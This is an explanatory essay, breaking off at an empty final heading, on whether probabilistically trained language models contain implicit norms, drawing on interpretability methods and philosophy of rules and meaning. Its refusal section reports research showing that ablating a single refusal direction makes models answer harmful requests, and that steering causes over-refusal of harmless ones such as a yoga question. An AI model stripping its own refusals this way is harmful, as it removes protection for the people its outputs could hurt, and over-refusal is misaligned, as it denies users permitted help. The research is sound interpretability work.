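# Do Probabilistically Trained Language Models Already Contain Implicit Norms?

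## Language models, internal features and the charge that norms are missing

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Alignment is the effort to make such systems behave as people think they should. Some critics hold that alignment has nothing inside the model to refer to, because a probability distribution over text describes what people say, not what anyone ought to say or do. Opponents of this view cite patterns of activity that researchers have found inside trained networks, which vary with the truth of a statement, the harmfulness of a request or the character that a reply expresses. In some cases, researchers have changed a model's behaviour by altering those patterns. The two sides disagree about whether training produces norms in the model, meaning standards by which conduct or judgement can be correct or incorrect,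 rather than merely usual or unusual.

### How a predictor becomes an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers have the network predict the next token throughout a body of text that often contains trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. At each step the network computes P(next token | all the tokens before it). An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to lower a penalty. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 2.3 for one tenth.

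This penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true, so a falsehood that many people repeat is a good prediction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that a city is in some country, but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" added, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

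Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the base model further on selected prompts with good replies, then use people's rankings of alternative replies to favour outputs that are helpful, honest and harmless (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The best-known method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to the rankings and trains the model to produce replies that score highly on it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes the resulting model as predicting the behaviour people endorse rather than how they actually behave.

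Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from the pre-training objective that a language model only ever predicts tokens. People who reason this way leave out post-training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of the system. Finding out what training has produced also requires studying the trained network, and most of the technical vocabulary in this dispute comes from attempts to do so.

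### Activations, directions and probes

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using the surrounding tokens. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In a large model, an activation has several thousand entries, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Researchers first tried to interpret single entries, or neurons, but this worked poorly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many of them. Much of the later work therefore looks for directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which some property varies. In this literature,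 a feature is a direction, or a small set of directions, that researchers take to represent an interpretable property.

Suppose each activation held only two numbers. A researcher runs a set of true statements and a set of false statements through the network. The activations average (2, 1) for the true statements and (0, 1) for the false ones, so the difference is (2, 0). Only its direction matters, so the researcher can scale it to length one, which gives (1, 0). The researcher then scores an activation by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the direction and adding the results. The cut-off is 1, the score of the midpoint between the two averages, (1, 1).

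A new statement produces the activation (1.7, −3). Its score is 1.7 × 1 + (−3) × 0 = 1.7, which is above 1, so the researcher's rule classifies the statement as true. The −3 doesn't affect the score because its weight is 0. The second number may track the statement's topic, its length, or anything else on which the true and false samples did not differ on average.

A simple classifier of this kind is called a probe. Marks and Tegmark built one from real activations in the same way, subtracting the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones and converting each score to a number between 0 and 1. Other probes fit a boundary between the two groups directly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) therefore defines a "truth direction" as the line at right angles to the plane that separates true from false. In the toy example, that plane is the vertical line through 1. The two methods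 can give different directions. If a second property varies along a line that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression (a standard way to fit a boundary) tilts its boundary to reduce the interference, and the difference of means can then be closer to the direction the researcher wanted. Fitted boundaries often classify slightly better, though. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that logistic regression and another fitted linear boundary were the most accurate, while the difference of means did reasonably well.

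The property a probe finds depends on its labelled examples. If every true statement in the toy sample had also been short, and every false one long, the same subtraction might have produced a direction for length. Even a probe that finds the right property shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it.

### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders

Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by changing the activation while the network is running and observing the output. In steering, they add the direction to the activation. For example, adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation at (0.2, 4) gives (2.2, 4), which moves its score from well below the cut-off to well above it. The network then computes its remaining layers from the altered activation. If it now labels the statement true when it would otherwise have labelled it false, the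 direction has some influence on the label.

Ablation means removing a direction. Setting the first entry to zero turns (1.7, −3) into (0, −3) and (0.2, 4) into (0, 4). Both statements now score 0, so they no longer differ along this direction. If some behaviour breaks down as a result, it depended on the information that was removed. Millière and Buckner cite a grammar experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

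A related method, patching, replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored its activations. They then gave it the statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with its stored counterpart, and recorded how far each replacement moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Researchers can use the results to decide where in the network to fit a probe.

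All of this requires the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of the first, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder converts an activation z into a much longer list h(z) in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list. In the basic version that Shu and colleagues set out, training minimises

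‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

where ẑ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in the list, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance: too high and the autoencoder loses information, too low and many entries are active at once and hard to interpret.

Each entry in the long list has its own direction in the original space. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers interpret an entry by finding the inputs that activate it most, or by intervening with its direction. Anthropic found an entry in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded strongly to phrases like "a generous and gracious man", and labelled it "sycophantic praise". Others have since used such directions to steer models' behaviour, including refusals, and *From Error Prediction to Causal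 Influence* (2026) concludes from this work that the directions can sometimes be used to control a model. Researchers choose the labels themselves, since the autoencoder supplies only a direction and a strength.

### The charge from linguistics

That gap between numbers and the names people give them is one of the critics' main points. *The problem of alignment* (Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, 2024) describes alignment as "the superimposition of normative structure onto a statistical model". On this description, the model is statistical throughout, and norms are added later from outside. The 2023 preprint of the same title separates three things one might want to align: whether outputs are well formed and relevant, whether they fit the world, and whether they are in some sense good. It places all three in the same tension between structure and statistics.

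They trace that tension to a postwar dispute in linguistics about whether meaning consists of discrete structures or continuous probabilities. Noam Chomsky argued for structure, using the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical. A statistical model of the 1950s might have assigned it as low a probability as the same words in reverse order, although any English speaker can tell that only the original is grammatical. Chomsky concluded that grammar is distinct from frequency. Around the same time, the American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues were trying to measure meaning numerically, an approach that Hristova and colleagues consider a precursor of the vectors in today's language models.

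The paper focuses mainly on researchers who wanted to combine the study of linguistic structure with statistics. The Moscow School, founded in 1956, brought structural linguists together with mathematicians to work on problems such as machine translation. Mark Dolukhanov, whose statistical study of communication influenced Soviet linguists, held that a language's structure limits which combinations of sounds can occur, and that one discovers this structure by studying how often they do occur. The linguist Lev Zinder extended the idea to words, arguing that grammar makes some sequences likely through agreement of gender or number, while meaning makes others likely, as with "starry night". Both men treated statistics as evidence of an underlying structure.

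Hristova and colleagues grant that language models develop a latent structure in training, and that it appears to be hierarchical. But they describe it as a collection of unlabelled vectors whose dimensions people must interpret, and which may have little to do with the structures behind human communication. It exists because it helps the model to generate text. Where probabilities have absorbed all structure, they argue, alignment has "no recourse but to the level at which those probabilities operate". An engineer who dislikes an output cannot point to the rule it broke, and can only make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

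"Norm" can mean what is statistically typical, as some continuations are in a trained distribution, or a socially accepted rule of discourse. When early chatbots produced racist or intrusive replies, those replies were not unusual given the statistics of the training text, yet people treated them as deviant. RLHF then moved the distribution towards what human raters judged desirable. The authors take this as a sign that at least two models of normativity coexist in one system. They also ask what "outside" position anyone could direct alignment from if all expression, including the expression of values, reduces to weights.

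In their own experiment, they gave ChatGPT the opening of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and asked it to "redact" the passage according to its assigned rules, then to redact each result in turn. "Buck Mulligan" became "Person A", then "Entity A", then "Entity", then "Being", until little was left of the scene except its grammar. They interpret this as alignment flattening a text into generalities. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad reading, because "redact" ordinarily means to black out sensitive details. They deliberately left the word unexplained, so the model may simply have followed the instruction. They object that the usual account of the problem is too simple, but they do not claim that language models are flawed or that alignment is misguided.

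*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026), a later essay in the same vein, is harsher. It argues that alignment handles very different departures from the expected with one "compressed normative vocabulary", so that a fabricated legal citation and an invented mythical beast count as the same kind of fault.

### The charge from statistics

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against the belief that one can derive the goal of alignment by observing people. They do not object to probabilities as such.

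They start from a general definition. Let θ be a model's parameters and ω the alignment target, and let f and g map them into a common space where the distance between them is ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖. Alignment is any process that changes θ in view of this distance, for instance to minimise it. The definition does not specify where ω comes from, and they use its source to distinguish two kinds of alignment. Alignment is empirical if ω consists of observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if ω results from axioms people set in advance. They combine this distinction with the one between "forward" alignment, before deployment, and "backward" alignment, during or after it.

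| | Empirical (target: observed behaviour) | Prescriptive (target: axioms) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | RLHF and other training on preferences. Rodemann and colleagues oppose it. | Training on written principles or rule-based rewards. They favour it. |
| Backward | Adjusting a deployed model after people have inspected how it works. They favour it. | Enforcing explicit rules on a deployed model. They favour it. |

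Part of Rodemann and colleagues' argument is that collecting more data reduces random sampling error but not other kinds of error. The people who rate replies may differ from the people the system will serve, those who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, and raters may favour the first option on a list. Statisticians have remedies, but these typically rest on assumptions about the population, such as the absence of hidden common causes, and Rodemann and colleagues already count such assumptions as prescriptive elements. Earlier replies from language models may also shape what people come to like, so preferences can change while the developer is trying to match them.

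Circular preferences are the example that bears most directly on norms. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People overwhelmingly accept this principle when they hear it, but in experiments they often violate it, particularly when there are many options. A system that copied their choices would copy these inconsistencies. The paper argues that such choices reflect limited oversight, and that the principle is a better guide to what people are after. It proposes asking about pairs one at a time, using the principle to infer further preferences, and skipping any question already answered this way, so that a circle never forms.

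They add a case from text generation, comparing two decoding strategies (rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities) on the older model GPT-2 XL. DoubleExp did better on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human-written text (87.2 against 82.8 overall). Contrastive search did better on a score built from coherence and lack of repetition (89.7 against 82.2), and human evaluators preferred it for coherence by 66% to 34%. This is evidence against using resemblance to human text as a target. It is weaker evidence against empirical targets in general, because the evaluators' choices are also observed behaviour. The paper concedes that training on preferences may be justified where good predictive performance is the only aim.

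Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, puts the point more starkly, applying David Hume's argument that factual premises alone cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be. A rater may pick reply A over reply B out of deep commitment, whim, conformity or a misunderstanding of the options. The record is the same in each case, and in Spizzirri's view more records cannot settle which it was, because they all concern what people chose. Using the records to estimate a utility function, a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes, requires assuming that people have one, and Spizzirri argues that this assumption is itself a normative commitment.

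Rodemann and colleagues class Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a list of stated principles, as prescriptive. Spizzirri objects that its training signal is still descriptive, because it measures only whether an output matches an instruction. The same reasoning seems to apply to the internal features that defenders cite. A direction for truth or for harm would be one more fact about a network, and something else would have to give it authority as a standard.

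## What would count as normative structure inside a model

Whether a fact about a network could amount to a standard depends on what it takes for anyone to have a standard. Suppose a library lends books for three weeks, and a reader has always returned hers on time. If she doesn't know there is a limit and simply passes the library every Saturday, her behaviour shows a regularity that happens to fit the rule. If she knows the limit but doesn't care about it, she represents the norm, as does someone who knows it and keeps books for months. If she goes in the rain on Thursday because her book is due on Friday, the norm guides her. If she returns a book a week late, agrees that she should have come sooner and pays the fine, she takes responsibility under the norm.

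Regularity, representation, guidance and responsibility can also occur separately in a language model. A model that declines nearly every request for a poison recipe shows a regularity. Representation requires an internal state that stands for what the norm is about, guidance requires that state to help cause the refusal, and responsibility requires the model to be answerable for what it did. Representing a norm also takes more than representing a property that matters to it. Both a pharmacist and a poisoner can tell whether a dose is lethal, and a feature might track this too, but the norm adds that nobody may give such a dose to a patient.

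### Rules and regularities

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is the usual starting point for separating rules from regularities. A teacher asks a pupil to write a series by adding 2 each time. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on as before. His earlier answers fit "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4" equally well, so we cannot tell from his record alone whether 1004 is a mistake. Writing the rule out does not settle it either, because he has to interpret what is written, and a rule for interpreting it would also need interpreting.

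The American philosopher Robert Brandom built on this discussion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, borrows his names for two mistaken theories. Regularism explains following a rule as behaving regularly. It cannot distinguish being bound by a rule from merely conforming to it, because whatever the pupil writes next will fit some pattern, and nothing he has written determines which pattern he should have followed. Regulism explains following a rule as formulating it and consulting it at every step, which starts the regress of interpretations. Brandom himself holds that norms are implicit in social practice. People treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, and someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others may challenge and that she may have to withdraw.

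Unlike the pupil, a language model has weights that fix a probability for every continuation of every text it can process, so there is a fact about how it would go on past 1000. That fact doesn't establish which continuations are correct, because the probabilities also cover the cases the model gets wrong. Saul Kripke made the corresponding point about people in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Someone who reliably forgets to carry when adding long numbers is disposed to give wrong answers, and no description of her dispositions shows that those answers are wrong.

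### Conformity, sensitivity and ownership

Sambrotta concludes that language models conform to patterns without following rules. When adults correct a child's speech, they treat the child as having made a commitment and as answerable for it. On Sambrotta's account, feedback in a model's post-training only adjusts statistical associations. Sambrotta also rejects some philosophers' view that chatbots are part of the way towards assertion, like young children learning to talk. Models respond to "a different kind of norm altogether", one that governs which tokens occur together, rather than partly grasping the norms of inference. Sambrotta therefore holds that a chatbot that offers reasons and retracts claims is simulating assertion.

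Part of Sambrotta's argument infers what a model must have learned from how it was trained, a step Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Training on co-occurrence could in principle produce a mechanism that tracks which conclusions follow from which premises, if that improves predictions, and Sambrotta presents no evidence from inside a network to rule this out. The social part of the argument is harder to answer. If commitment and entitlement are statuses within a community, no arrangement of activations could constitute them, just as no brain scan could show that someone is married. But by the same reasoning, nothing inside a human head is a norm. If the social part is right, models lack standing in a community, but they could still contain much of what guides a person.

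Brandom's theory does not clearly favour the sceptics. In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) takes a sentence's content to be its role as a premise and conclusion in implications. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that this approach suits the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their view is compatible with the sceptics' if a model can reproduce the inferential roles of sentences without holding a speaker's statuses.

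In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. Norm-sensitivity is the capacity to track norms and adjust to them through learned patterns of behaviour. Norm-responsibility is the capacity to recognise that a norm binds one, to own one's commitments and to be accountable for breaking them. Leighton regards the two as different in kind and attributes only norm-sensitivity to models. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user corrects it. The model apologises and confirms that the capital is Canberra, because the correction is now part of the text it is continuing and because human raters rewarded such replies in training. It has adjusted to the correction without owning the mistake, and in a new conversation it may say Sydney again.

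Leighton argues that neither the reasoning models write out before answering nor memory that lasts between conversations changes this. A responsible speaker would have to recognize her earlier reasoning as her own, treat it as constraining what she says later, and respond to any conflict by defending, revising or retracting what she said. A model may conclude that an action is right in one conversation and wrong in another, with no pressure to reconcile the two. Leighton treats this as familiar and reports no measurements of how often it happens in current systems.

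The Canberra example does not quite establish sensitivity to a norm of accuracy. If the user had wrongly insisted on Sydney, a model that apologised just as readily would be responding to the user's displeasure, and Sambrotta's description would fit it better than Leighton's. Holding to Canberra would be some evidence that the model was tracking accuracy. Cases in which the norm and the usual pattern differ are therefore better evidence than smooth conversation, and evidence about which internal states the behaviour depends on would be better still.

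### Norms that nobody can state

Hristova and colleagues objected that an engineer who dislikes an output can only adjust probabilities, because there is no rule to point to. That matters less given that many human norms are not rules either. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give the example of how close to stand in conversation. People who share a culture generally agree on who is standing too close, but they cannot state a rule that produces their judgments. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit. Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, can be put into words and reasoned from.

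Leibo and colleagues' theory treats people as predictors. Each person has a network that works like a language model and completes patterns, in effect predicting what someone like her does in a situation like this. Explicit norms affect her when she recalls them, much as instructions in a prompt affect a model. Repetition stores implicit norms in the network's weights, and they affect her without being recalled. They think this is why implicit norms tend to override explicit ones when the two conflict, and why argument seldom changes implicit norms. They compare this to the finding that retraining a language model changes its behaviour more robustly than prompting does. They also cite an experiment in which people under mental load kept their moral judgements while the effects of rationalisation disappeared.

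This helps the defenders, because if human norms mostly lie in learned weights and are hard to put into words, the absence of a written rule inside a language model is no evidence that it lacks norms. Brandom's argument against regulism supports the same conclusion, since explicit rules work only for people who already have an unstated grasp of how to apply them.

But Leibo and colleagues think a norm requires more than weights. They call behaviour normative when a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is social information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose a passenger in a quiet train carriage would probably answer her phone, so p(answer) > p(ignore). After she sees others glare at a man who answers his, p(answer) < p(ignore). The glare can affect anyone who sees it or hears about it later, and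 the norm has force because many people represent and apply it in similar ways.

One person's weights thus contain only her own grasp of the norm. A language model's weights might contain something similar, without the model belonging to any group that holds it to the norm. The theory assumes that people produce behaviour the way language models do, so defenders cannot use it as independent evidence that models resemble people.

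### Whether the outputs mean anything

The discussion so far has assumed that a model's words have meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that they do not, because words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, a model that prints "lying is wrong" has not stated a norm, and nothing it prints can be literally true or false.

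One account of normative structure inside a model starts with ambiguity. When a speaker called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal and everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, most people would judge that she said something false, even though her audience could interpret her words as true. More generally, marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and many conventions could govern them. A speaker's intention helps determine which convention applies, for example whether "boot" refers to footwear or to part of a car. These intentions need not be conscious. On this account, an implicit belief about meaning consists of internal units that correspond to expressions and model their semantic properties. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour.

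Their case against models rests largely on how models process text. Tokenisers divide words by how often strings of characters occur, not by what they mean. The letters of "bat" receive the same vector whether the word means the animal or the club. A transformer can also process proteins or brain scans, so in their view it cannot encode that its vectors stand for language at all. Finally, training rewards only the prediction of tokens.

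The argument about vectors applies only at the point where a token enters the network. Later layers take account of the surrounding text, so, as Leibo and colleagues note, "bank" ends up with different representations for a river bank and a money bank. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, correctly, that any set of vectors admits infinitely many interpretations, but so does any pattern of firing neurons. Their definition of implicit attitudes is a bigger problem for their argument. If an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, researchers can look for one with probes and interventions, and the training objective alone cannot rule it out.

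Other philosophers think that a model could borrow its meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence on a website. She still refers to Peano when she repeats it, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Kripke, answer that borrowing also requires an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Leighton offers a different reply, that maps and inscriptions have no intentions either, but have content because people draw inferences from them, rely on them and correct them. This may show that a model's outputs have content, but it gives little reason to think that its internal features do, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory reads them.

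An earlier paper, *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023), avoids the problem by starting from another theory of meaning. It defines meaning as a relation in which one experience, the sign, picks out another, its object. Concepts make such relations possible. A child who learns the word "fairness" connects it with effort, reward, norms of behaviour and much else, and invokes all of these when she protests that something is unfair. For a language model, the text so far is the sign and the next token is the object, and training builds the clusters of representations that serve as its concepts. Pock and colleagues conclude that a model trained on enough representative text grasps morality "in concept" before anyone tries to align it.

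This definition will not persuade anyone who thinks that meaning requires intentions, since it leaves them out. It also gives the defenders less than they need. On this account, the model grasps the whole contradictory range of moral views in its training text, so it represents norms, but this does not yet single out one by which the model's own conduct could be right or wrong. Pock and colleagues value this breadth and complain that alignment removes moral systems and leaves behind the idiosyncratic values of the aligners. They also acknowledge gaps, such as cultures with strong oral traditions and few written records.

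### Five tests

To assess a particular feature, researchers need something more definite than a grasp of morality. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, provides much of it. She considers a system that performs a task on which some outputs are better than others. Its lower layers turn an input s into an activation h(s), and its upper layers turn h(s) into an output. The pattern of activations across the task's inputs represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

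- *Information*: the pattern bears information about Z.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s.

In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of the network can represent a word as a verb, affect the judgement, and be wrong. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

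The first three of the five tests for normative structure come from her criteria. The other two, generality and organisation, are added because a norm has to do more than an ordinary representation.

| Test | What has to be true | How researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The feature varies with a property that matters to the norm. | Fit a probe and try it on new examples. |
| Use | The feature makes a difference to behaviour. | Steer or ablate it. |
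| Possible error | The feature, or the behaviour it guides, can go wrong. | Find failures, correct the activation and see whether the output improves. |
| Generality | The feature works across topics, wordings and tasks. | Repeat the probes and interventions on unfamiliar kinds of case. |
| Organisation | Features have stable relations of scope, exception, priority and correction. | Set norms against each other and vary the circumstances. |

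Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error is a criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be right for representation in general, but a norm must be possible to breach.

Carrying information is not enough to make error possible. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses "information" to mean whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so information is always true, while a representation may be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar point about the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of carrying information, on which a state cannot carry the information that it is raining unless it is raining. A rock and the liquid in a thermometer both get warmer in the sun. People sometimes say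 that a thermometer is wrong but never that a rock is, and the natural explanation is that a thermometer has the function of representing temperature.

A feature in a network might get its function from learning. Harding draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a behaviour can acquire a function when selection or learning stabilises it. She notes that language models complicate this, because pre-training and later tuning have different objectives. For example, completing "The city of Paris is not in" with "France" is a success if the system's function is to predict text, but a mistake if its function is to state facts. Anyone who calls the output an error therefore has to specify which function they mean.

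A model can also err in two ways. It can classify a harmful request as harmless, which is a mistake about the case, or it can detect the harm and comply anyway, which is a breach of the norm. A feature that acts as a norm must therefore influence the model's output without always determining it, since otherwise the model could never breach the norm.

Generality matters because Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* treats this restriction as a weakness in the criteria as a general account of representation. A feature that separates harmful from harmless requests only when users phrase them as blunt questions may represent bluntness rather than harm. Someone who has a norm against helping poisoners can apply it to requests she has never seen before, whether they take the form of a polite letter, a short story or a chemistry exercise.

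No single feature can pass the test of organisation. A doctor's duty of confidentiality covers what her patients tell her, but in some places it gives way when a patient threatens someone's life. If she discloses too much, there are procedures for complaint and repair. A model with separate features for honesty, privacy and danger would have some parts of such a structure, but it might combine them differently from one prompt to the next. Raphaël Millière doubts that current models can deliberate about conflicts between norms. Other researchers propose adding the missing relations through explicit, structured models of value.

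The five tests provide evidence about representation and guidance, but not about responsibility as Sambrotta and Leighton understand it. A model could therefore pass all five without being responsible for any of its commitments.

### The defenders' argument

With these distinctions in place, the defenders' case runs as follows:

1. Language models have internal features that separate norm-relevant cases, such as true from false statements or harmful from harmless requests.
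2. These features guide the models' behaviour.
3. They arose from fitting probabilities.
4. General, organised features that guide behaviour are the reference point that critics ask for.

So training already supplies the reference point.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because features can separate cases and guide behaviour without being general or organised. A feature that responded to a few alarming words and triggered refusals would satisfy the first two premises, but nobody could use it to decide whether a refusal was right. Defenders therefore also have to show that the features they cite are general and organised.

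The premise about origins is also ambiguous, because "fitting probabilities" might mean pre-training alone or include post-training. Including post-training makes the premise easier to defend, but critics can then answer that the norms came from the raters or from the developers' instructions. The claim about what critics ask for is conceptual, so no experiment on a network could establish it. Spizzirri would presumably reject that claim, for the reason he takes from Hume.

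### Which end of the line

Another difficulty is that the geometry of a line does not make either end the one to aim for. In the earlier toy example, reversing the direction from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) changes a true statement's score from 1.7 to −1.7 and moves the cut-off from 1 to −1. True statements now fall below the cut-off, but every statement is still classified the same way. A liar needs to separate true statements from false ones at least as well as an honest person does, and could use the same direction to do it.

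The same holds for harm. Imagine two models with identical lower layers, which give each request a harm score h of 1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The upper layers then compute the probability of refusing:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wh))

Two models could have the same lower layers, which represent harmfulness along one direction, but differ in w, the weight that determines how that direction affects refusal. In one model w is 3, so it refuses harmful requests about 95% of the time and harmless ones about 5% of the time. In the other, w is −3 and the percentages are reversed, so it usually helps with requests about poisoning someone and refuses requests for a cake recipe. A researcher who studied only the lower layers would find the same direction and the same probe accuracy in both models, so the geometry of those layers alone cannot show that a model has a norm against harm.

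Defenders can reply that the asymmetry comes from how the network uses the direction. The sign of w is as much a fact about the network as the direction is, and steering can reveal it. Adding the harm direction makes the model with w = 3 refuse more and the model with w = −3 refuse less. This is a good but partial answer, and it requires interventions as well as probes. Steering shows only which way each model tends to go, and a tendency inside the network is still a regularity, like the tendencies of Kripke's forgetful adder.

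Possible error and organisation could add what the sign of w leaves out. Suppose a model starts to answer a dangerous request, detects the harm halfway through, stops and withdraws what it has written. Suppose it does this across many kinds of dangerous request, but not when it has started to answer a harmless one. The two ends of the line would then have different roles in how the model corrects itself, and there would be some reason to call its first few sentences a mistake by its own standard. The reversed model could have a mirror-image procedure that detects and corrects harmless answers. It would also have a standard, but, like a pirate crew's strict code, that standard would give outsiders no reason to obey it.

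## Refusal and the judgement that a request is harmful

In the imaginary models that refused poison recipes or cake recipes, detecting harm and refusing were separate steps. They may also be separate in real chat models, or a single feature may do both. Researchers first found a feature for refusal and only later looked for a separate one for harm.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that one direction in each largely governed whether it refused. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have declined, and adding it made them decline harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined a request about the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

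The added direction might have made the network represent yoga as harmful, which then led to the refusal. Or it may have triggered a refusal directly, and the model then completed the sentence with a typical excuse. The direction came from comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, this comparison can't separate harmfulness from refusal, just as a comparison of true and false statements can't separate truth from length if the true ones all happen to be short.

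### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may ask a text-only model for a drawing, or ask it to summarise a document without attaching one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Six of the sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two contain requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person, and two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. They used three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights.

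Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Recomputing one set's direction from different requests usually gave a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the gaps. The directions vary mostly with the reason for refusing, and less with the kind of harm. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for XSTest were almost at right angles (−0.06).

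The team steered the models along each direction on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. By itself, this is weak evidence that these different directions affect behaviour in the same way, since any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything.

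Weaker steering is more informative. At a moderate strength, the direction for unqualified professional advice led Gemma to refuse 82% of harmless requests, while the direction for incomplete requests led it to refuse only 38%. Part of that gap arises because some directions take effect at lower strengths than others. The direction for help with crimes, at that moderate strength, led Gemma to refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless requests. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave almost the same result, 100% and 66%, at twice the strength. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions work like one control knob, which raises correct refusals and over-refusals together. The data support this only roughly, because the model already refused about 90% or more of harmful requests at the weakest strength, which left little room for the directions to differ in correct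 refusals.

The wording of the refusals changed more clearly. In one example, the request concerned stealing money from an old lady. The model replied that an AI is not capable of stealing when given the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and that stealing is not right when given the direction for help with crimes. A language model that classified the replies put all 25 of Gemma's refusals with the first direction in the category of limited abilities. For Llama and Qwen, however, the largest category with that direction was ordinary safety refusals (48% and 64%), so the link between direction and stated reason is less reliable in those models.

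These differences could have come from the topics of the requests. To check, the team rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same topic, then recomputed the directions. Without steering, Gemma's response to a question about human taxidermy included the objection that it is illegal. When Gemma was steered with a recomputed direction, the objection was instead that an AI cannot perform taxidermy.

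### A shared core and its additions

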